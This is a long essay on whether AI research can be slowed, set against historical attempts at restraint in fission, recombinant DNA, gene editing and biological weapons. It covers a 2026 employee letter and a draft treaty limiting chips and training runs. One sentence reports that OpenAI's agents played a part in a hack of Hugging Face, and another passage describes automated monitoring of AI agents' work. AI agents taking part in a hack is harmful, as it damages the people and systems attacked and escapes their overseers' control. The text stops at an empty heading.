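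Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted more attention. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and that his departure added to public anxiety about AI. Within days, Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development. Coxon does not deserve all the credit, since Amodei gave other reasons in his essay and the heads of both companies had already expressed support for pacing in July.

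### When employees act together

Employees have more power when many of them threaten to leave at once, because an employer can't replace most of its staff quickly. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The employees were defending their chief executive rather than restraining research, and they could have continued the same work at Microsoft. People who want to stop that work altogether have to give up much more.

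Some Google employees tried to restrain their company in 2018. Google was helping with Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started the year before to find people and objects in drone footage with machine learning. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. The signers were under 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

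After Google withdrew from the Pentagon's Project Maven in response to an employee protest, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the software company Palantir. In 2024 it awarded Palantir a contract for Maven software worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. The protest changed what one company did for several years but didn't end the project. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the Pentagon's work, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

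In a similar later dispute, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist pressure to loosen such limits, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Even an entire frontier developer was therefore potentially replaceable. If every company capable of the work had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or compel a company to cooperate.

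### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for help in slowing all the developers together. It had 1,134 signatories at publication, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

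The signatories wrote that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace frontier AI development, so that it could be slowed later if necessary. The Decoder emphasised that they did not ask for a pause.

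The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatories made on the first evening, which uses LinkedIn for the size of each company:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Google staff counted with it | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The combined share is about 4%, close to the share of Alphabet's staff who opposed Project Maven. But the employee totals include people who do no research, and the signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leike also signed, as an Anthropic employee.

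Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it was probably less risky there than opposing Maven had been at Google. Nobody threatened to stop work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI signatory, wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone and that survival therefore required coordination. His colleague Geoff Penington warned that a joint slowdown could break competition law. Both comments accept much of the argument that one researcher or company can't stop AI research, but reject the conclusion that it can't be stopped at all.

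Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter understated the danger with phrases such as "may need", and thought security measures would be useless against machines that could rapidly improve themselves. thezvi agreed that the danger was greater than the letter suggested but defended the mild wording, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how large the risk was or whether it was time to slow down. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many people in the industry want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence of how many would use it.

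The letter's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier that its agents played a part in the hack of Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the hack had shaken Altman, who said the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing. Amodei's essay followed eight days later.

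The signatories had asked only the federal government for help. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. In November, the leading developers released new models as usual. The letter made it more respectable inside the industry to talk about slowing down and may have helped Amodei go further in public, but it did not produce an agreed way to slow down.

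### Leverage when AI does the research

Refusing to work gives researchers leverage only while companies need their labour. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

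Anthropic produced these figures itself. It built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Outsiders have no standard method for comparing companies, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself warned about using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The company sells Claude as a research tool, so it has a commercial reason to report a high number. The figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers, since people still choose the tasks and check the results.

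For now, automation may make some people harder to do without. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would still take 74% of the original time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers who stopped work together could hold up a great deal of research, unless the company chose to skip their reviews.

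That leverage shrinks as AI takes over the bottlenecks too. The employment formula also becomes misleading. When a company can use AI agents instead of people, its demand for researchers becomes more elastic, and *d*/(*d* + *s*) rises towards 1. A researcher who leaves then reduces human employment by almost one worker, but the research continues because agents do the work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

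Fewer people would also be able to see what was happening and warn others. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and staff see around 50 of the most serious cases. The staff who review these cases could still warn the public about a danger after the company no longer needed employees to do the research, provided that it kept people in those jobs and they were free to speak.

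## What earlier attempts to hold back research achieved

Scientists in other fields have tried to hold back research while it still depended on them, and governments have tried to do so by treaty. People who think AI research is unstoppable often say that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues similarly in *The Coming Wave* (2023). *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum essay, responds to him with cases in which societies rejected a technology. It is hard to test whether a technology has been stopped for good, since any ban may still fail later, but the record does show how long restraint lasted, who refused to take part, and why.

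### Szilard's plan to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. A neutron would strike a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of which would do the same. After 80 doublings, the reaction would be splitting about 10²⁴ nuclei at once, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the physicists' letters and recollections, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted money.

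In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought it cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it cautious to assume one would happen. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to cable him if they decided to. Joliot's team heard nothing more for weeks, and in mid-March it published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

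The teams at Columbia had just found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. No one had yet published how many neutrons each split nucleus releases. If the number was high enough, a chain reaction was possible.

On 31 March Szilard's group cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

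Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the team might lose credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. Weart thinks the plan might have seemed more plausible to the French if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

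The Columbia physicists then released their papers, which they had held back for about three weeks. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to two ministries. Germany held a secret meeting on fission a week later, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

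One laboratory's refusal was enough to undo everyone else's agreement, which is an example of the unanimity problem. But Szilard could not have gained much time even with Joliot's help. Ord notes that once Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer knew about fission, they each realised within about a week of one another that a chain reaction might be possible.

### The American censorship and the graphite measurement

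Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, and he later persuaded a graduate student to withhold a doctoral thesis already in proof. He suggested that the government pay young physicists extra for not publishing, since they had not yet made their names. An admiral replied that the physicists could censor themselves if they wished.

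That June, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, without realising that it was the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested, which strengthened the case for censorship. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already argued for it at a National Research Council meeting early that month, and he came to head a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication. Sensitive papers went only to a few researchers, and Breit promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks he had stopped American physicists from publishing anything important about fission, without a law or government help. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that when researchers led by Glenn Seaborg discovered plutonium at the end of the year, journals withheld the details until after the war.

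Breit had several advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. France was falling to Germany, so few colleagues still thought the danger remote. He needed agreement in only one country, where nearly all important physics papers passed through one editor. He also let authors keep the credit for their discoveries, which removed one of Joliot's objections.

The most consequential secret may have been a measurement of how readily graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940, Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper but agreed after the physicist overseeing their work at Columbia also asked him. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too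 many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Ord's account gives some reason to doubt that withholding Fermi's graphite measurements kept the Germans from using graphite. Soviet physicists also measured graphite correctly and published the result in an American journal in 1940, but neither the Germans nor the British, who had both measured it incorrectly, seem to have noticed. German scientists might have paid more attention to Fermi, but they could have missed his paper too. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because it looked cheaper.

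MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons. For example, German physicists arranged their uranium inefficiently in layers until February 1945. Germany also never came close to matching the American programme, which employed 125,000 people at its peak. Withholding the measurement had almost no downside for the Americans, so it was sensible even if it changed nothing.

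### The Soviet bomb

Secrecy was much less effective against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American and British projects. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which has a larger share of the rare isotope that splits easily. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, and they almost immediately found a layout that worked. Spies also told them about plutonium.

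Even successful censorship revealed information. Ord describes how Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when prominent physicists stopped publishing. In August 1945 the American government released a history of the project that left out key details, but one sentence about a problem called reactor poisoning slipped into the first edition. The editors removed it from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

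Hiroshima also showed that a bomb was feasible, which had been the most valuable secret. Before 1945, a government had to decide whether to spend a fortune on something that might take decades or never work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, at least partly because it looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead. Chinese commentators made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal to slow AI. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Secrecy accounts for only part of the delay, because they also needed time to produce plutonium and learn the tacit skills of weapons design.

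### Why so few countries have the bomb

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although by 1949 two rival powers had them and much of the science was public. If knowledge and competition were enough, dozens of countries should have built them since. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless his government's efforts to prevent it succeeded. By the end of 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear device and Israel probably had weapons too. Today's nine are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, the only addition since 1998.

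In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered. States abandoned most of them, between 71% and 76% if only the nine current nuclear powers count as successes. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them.

Kennedy meant his forecast as a warning, so it may exaggerate how far nuclear weapons would have spread without efforts to stop them. Some countries on Maas's list barely began a weapons programme, and others found the bomb too expensive or could rely on an ally's weapons. *Efficacy of AI Activism* credits protest with only 1–15% of the influence on Sweden's decision to stop its programme in the late 1960s. But governments also worked hard to limit the spread. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons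 promised not to get them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

Nuclear weapons were easier to restrain because they require enriched uranium or plutonium. About 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants that enriched uranium. Natural uranium was much harder to control. By 1945 the Americans and British controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but low-grade ore is so common that others could always find some.

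After the war, small teams developed working centrifuges for uranium enrichment, which Ord says were about 50 times more efficient than earlier methods. Pakistan later built its programme around stolen centrifuge designs. More efficient methods helped later entrants, but only a few countries used them to build a bomb. AI developers have less time to adjust to a gain of that size. At the rates of catch-up algorithmic progress that researchers have estimated, the compute needed to reach an existing capability would fall 50-fold in about one to three and a half years.

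### Recombinant DNA

Biologists restrained their own work in the 1970s without the pressure of a war. They had learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment.

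In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause for the seven months it lasted.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Some participants, including James Watson, who had signed the original letter, objected to any new rules. The majority agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to hold off on the most dangerous experiments. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

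The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, though many companies chose to follow them. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. The researchers destroyed the results and started again, but the public learned of the incident only months later.

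The rules also influenced who first made human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined it. Scientists working with the new company Genentech faced fewer restrictions because they assembled the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, and they succeeded that summer.

The NIH began loosening its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval. Years of this work had caused no known illness, and tests suggested that laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the lab. By then, companies also expected large profits. Because the evidence of safety and the prospect of profit came at the same time, the case does not show whether scientists would have kept strict rules if the danger had proved real.

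Berg and his colleagues delayed a few genetic engineering experiments for months and steered the rest for several years. That was what they had asked for, and they never tried to stop the field permanently. It helped that a single agency could withdraw a researcher's funding, and that nobody expected to lose a war or a company by waiting seven months.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that future generations inherit the change. It became much more practical after 2012, when researchers showed that a tool called CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen places. In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals for restraint. One wanted a halt to research that altered human reproductive cells, and the other, which included Berg, wanted to discourage attempts to create edited children while discussion continued.

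A month later a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. They did not oppose laboratory research on embryos.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored the declaration. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation he was imitating, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection from an HIV-positive father. Other scientists, including many in China, condemned him almost unanimously. A few colleagues abroad had known of his plans, but none had stopped him or warned the public. A third edited child was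 born in 2019.

That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create edited children. By the end of 2025 no one had reported the birth of another edited child, although new American companies had announced they were working towards safe embryo editing.

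He Jiankui's experiment is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, since he appears to have thought he was doing good. It also shows that a norm can survive one person breaking it. Hospitals and governments became stricter afterwards, and other scientists had little to gain by copying him. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually test embryos and choose a healthy one, so demand for editing has been small. Companies offering to make children healthier or more intelligent might create much more demand.

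### The treaty on biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. His advisers thought these weapons were unreliable, and the country already had nuclear ones to deter its enemies. Britain had proposed a ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Nearly 190 countries have joined it, agreeing not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

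The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug business. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who produced smallpox, plague and anthrax for use as weapons and genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Biologists in the West had paused similar experiments in 1974.

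The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so other countries had little chance of proving a violation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The American government maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

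Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. If so, the treaty failed as an assurance game does, because neither side could confirm that the other had stopped. Soviet leaders may also have wanted biological weapons regardless of what the Americans did.

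The Biological Weapons Convention had some success. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and most countries that could make them seem not to have tried. But one capable state hid a huge programme for about two decades by using ordinary-looking fermenters and laboratories. This concealment matters more for AI than the number of countries that complied, because one secret programme might be enough to develop a dangerous system.

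### Lists of abandoned technologies

Four cases are too few to show how often restraint works. Maas has collected about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many still need investigation. His examples in *Verfassungsblog* include an American programme to change the weather during the Vietnam War, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. He attributes their abandonment to causes such as treaties, fear of accidents, cost and disputes between ministries. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had banned the machines.

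Researchers at AI Impacts look for a narrower kind of case. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but resisted because of ethical concerns or risks to other people. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers have investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value at stake | What held it back |
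|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local and national opposition; political decisions |
| Deliberate infection in vaccine trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards refused or discouraged trials |

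In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws several lessons from these cases. Regulators have a strong incentive to say no, since they get the blame when something they approve goes wrong but little credit when it goes well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. American safety rules raised the cost of building nuclear power plants about tenfold, so companies built fewer and had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. Respected scientists can break a taboo as well as uphold it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

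But Korzekwa doubts that anybody was as tempted as you would expect from the totals. If society gains a trillion dollars, a drug company that can collect only a little of it may have no strong reason to fight an ethics board. Geoengineering is harder to dismiss as a temptation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and benefit a single large country by at least tens of billions. Governments might still reasonably decline, because nobody knows enough about the side effects.

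### Forgotten technologies and unattractive ones

Any list of earlier attempts to hold back research has a selection problem, which can mislead in either direction. The weapons that states built are well known, while proposals that never got past planning receive little attention. Maas argues that this makes people too pessimistic about restraint. When they do hear of an abandoned weapon, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could.

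Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40. If historians remember 90% of the ones built but only 10% of the ones abandoned, they will know of 54 that were built and four that were abandoned. Restraint will seem to have happened about 7% of the time instead of 40%.

People looking for examples of restraint are mistaken to count technologies that nobody wanted much. Maas's list of 160 cases includes Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which would have been far too large for any military target. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. If only a tenth of the cases involved a real temptation, the list contains 16 useful examples. Calculating how often restraint succeeds would also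 require counting the equally tempting technologies that people went on to build.

Nuclear weapons are valuable evidence partly because historians have searched for failed and abandoned programmes as well as successful ones, and because nobody doubts that the bomb works or that states have wanted it. These cases are enough to disprove the claim that a powerful technology must spread to everyone who could build it, but not the claim that somebody will always build it first.

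### Where AI falls among these cases

The cases differ in how much money and military power people could gain from the research, what they needed to do it, how many could do it, and whether others could catch them. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private profit** | Low | High, after a few years | Low so far | Almost none | Very high |
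| **Military value** | Very high | Low at first | Low | Disputed | High |
| **Scarce materials** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | None | Few | Advanced chips |
| **Visibility of violations** | High for tests, moderate for plants | Low | Low before a birth | Low | High for data centres, low for how developers use them |
| **Capable actors** | Five great powers, later dozens of states | Dozens of laboratories, later thousands | Many clinics and laboratories | Most industrial states | A handful, with followers months behind |
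| **Result** | Slow spread | Short pause, then steering | One known violator | Open programmes ended, a secret one grew | Undecided |

Profit is the biggest difference between AI and the technologies that people have held back for a long time. No company was earning billions from embryo editing or anthrax when governments banned them. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* raises the objection that AI is also much more tempting than nuclear power, because a company can train and release a model within a year and may recover its costs a few years later. Nuclear plants take far longer to build and pay for themselves, so politicians who regulated them gave up benefits that were still distant.

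Maas similarly finds, from a wider collection of cases, that states and companies most easily abandoned a technology when it took a long time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Korzekwa adds that scientists made geoengineering taboo while the field was young, whereas many people have already built careers in AI.

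AI's military value also suggests that research will be hard to restrain, but less clearly. States have strong reasons to want AI for hacking and intelligence, and similar reasons led them to refuse to give up nuclear weapons. Yet the most powerful states agreed to limit how many nuclear weapons they kept and where they tested them. The researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The United States and China do not yet agree that AI puts them in a similar position.

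AI's material requirements look more like those of nuclear weapons than those of biology. A frontier developer needs many advanced chips, while He Jiankui could order most of what he needed from ordinary suppliers. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and a small number of participants also made cooperation easier for Breit than it would have been in a field with thousands of laboratories. But developers behind the frontier need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of capability, so AI could gradually come to resemble biological weapons, which many states could produce in secret.

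How easily inspectors can detect a violation depends on what the rule forbids. An inspector can recognise a large data centre, but Korzekwa points out that it may be hard to tell whether the centre is training a new AI model or updating a search engine. Biological weapons inspectors would face the same problem with a factory that can make vaccines or anthrax. He also worries that, while two nuclear power plants are perhaps twice as dangerous as one, a single very capable AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a limit that succeeded as well as the NPT, with four countries outside it, would still fail.

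This last objection applies more to a permanent halt than to a slowdown. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a large group of states can keep a technology rare for decades, and the recombinant DNA moratorium shows that a short pause can hold when researchers trust each other and know when it will end. Neither case shows that a group can restrain a technology its members already sell at a large profit.

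### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many proposals for controlling AI draw on nuclear arms control. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with the objections to doing so.

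Critics say AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Offices, hospitals and armies can all use AI, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose. Companies rather than governments lead AI development, and software is harder to detect than uranium. AI also changes faster than treaties do. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas everyone had seen at Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do before governments began to negotiate.

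Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the nuclear analogy can still be useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and arms races, and they can learn from approaches that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss, because serious statesmen once considered an equally ambitious plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under international control. Even when a nuclear policy would not work for AI, she thinks researchers learn something by finding out why.

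Hatz's defence works better for historians than for people who want to know whether restraint will succeed, because a comparison can suggest ideas without supplying evidence that they would work. She also chose works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, so it is unsurprising that most of them present it as useful. They disagree, however, about its lessons. Ord takes Soviet spying as evidence that a leading AI project could not keep its key ideas secret for long, and therefore should not postpone safety research until it has built a powerful system. Others conclude that chips could play the role in AI agreements that uranium plays in nuclear ones, and Mauricio Baker argues that states could verify limits on chips about as well as they have verified nuclear agreements, if they prepare in time.

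Girish Sastry and his colleagues, who support controls on chips, concede that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for a detector to find. They also point to a danger with no close nuclear equivalent. Enriching uranium for one bomb does not supply material for others, but anyone with the necessary hardware can run a model once its developer releases the weights.

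## What governments could restrict in AI research

Once a developer has released a model's weights, governments can do little about who runs it. Proposals to restrain AI research therefore focus on earlier stages, where governments could restrict chips, training runs, publication or the researchers themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these proposals. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades.

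The draft comes from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, so their estimates of what inspectors could manage may be optimistic. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The staff estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

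### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest target because few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments with influence over these companies can require a licence for each sale and track new chips to their destination.

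Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's 16-chip limit is far below the size they are confident agencies could detect.

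A secret project might need only a small share of the world's chips. If the world has AI compute equal to 17 million H100s, as Stanford HAI estimates, a project that hid 1% of it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest the draft allows, would need about 160 H100s over the same period. The project would also need engineers, electricity and chips for experiments, any of which might reveal it.

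Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the owners do with them. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with only slow connections could run models for customers but not train large ones. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun part of a declared job to check that the results match. Monitoring devices built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

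### Training runs above a threshold

The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and need permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

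DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the maximum, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the maximum. Companies could keep running such models but not improve them much.

The training limits work together with the limit on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small group could secretly break the lower limit much more easily than the upper one. But groups could get around this by combining their chips. A hundred such clusters working together over the internet could reach 10²⁴ in a week if they lost no efficiency. The draft forbids this, but to enforce the ban, someone would have to notice the data passing between the clusters. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for training a model across scattered locations.

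Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a low compute threshold partly to leave room for error, so the draft would also prohibit many harmless models unless officials granted exceptions.

Governments could require safety tests for runs above a threshold instead of halting them, or they could let the threshold rise slowly. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development requires much the same monitoring as halting it if governments want to be highly confident of compliance. A government that accepts less certainty could rely on company reports and legal liability instead.

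### Publication and research

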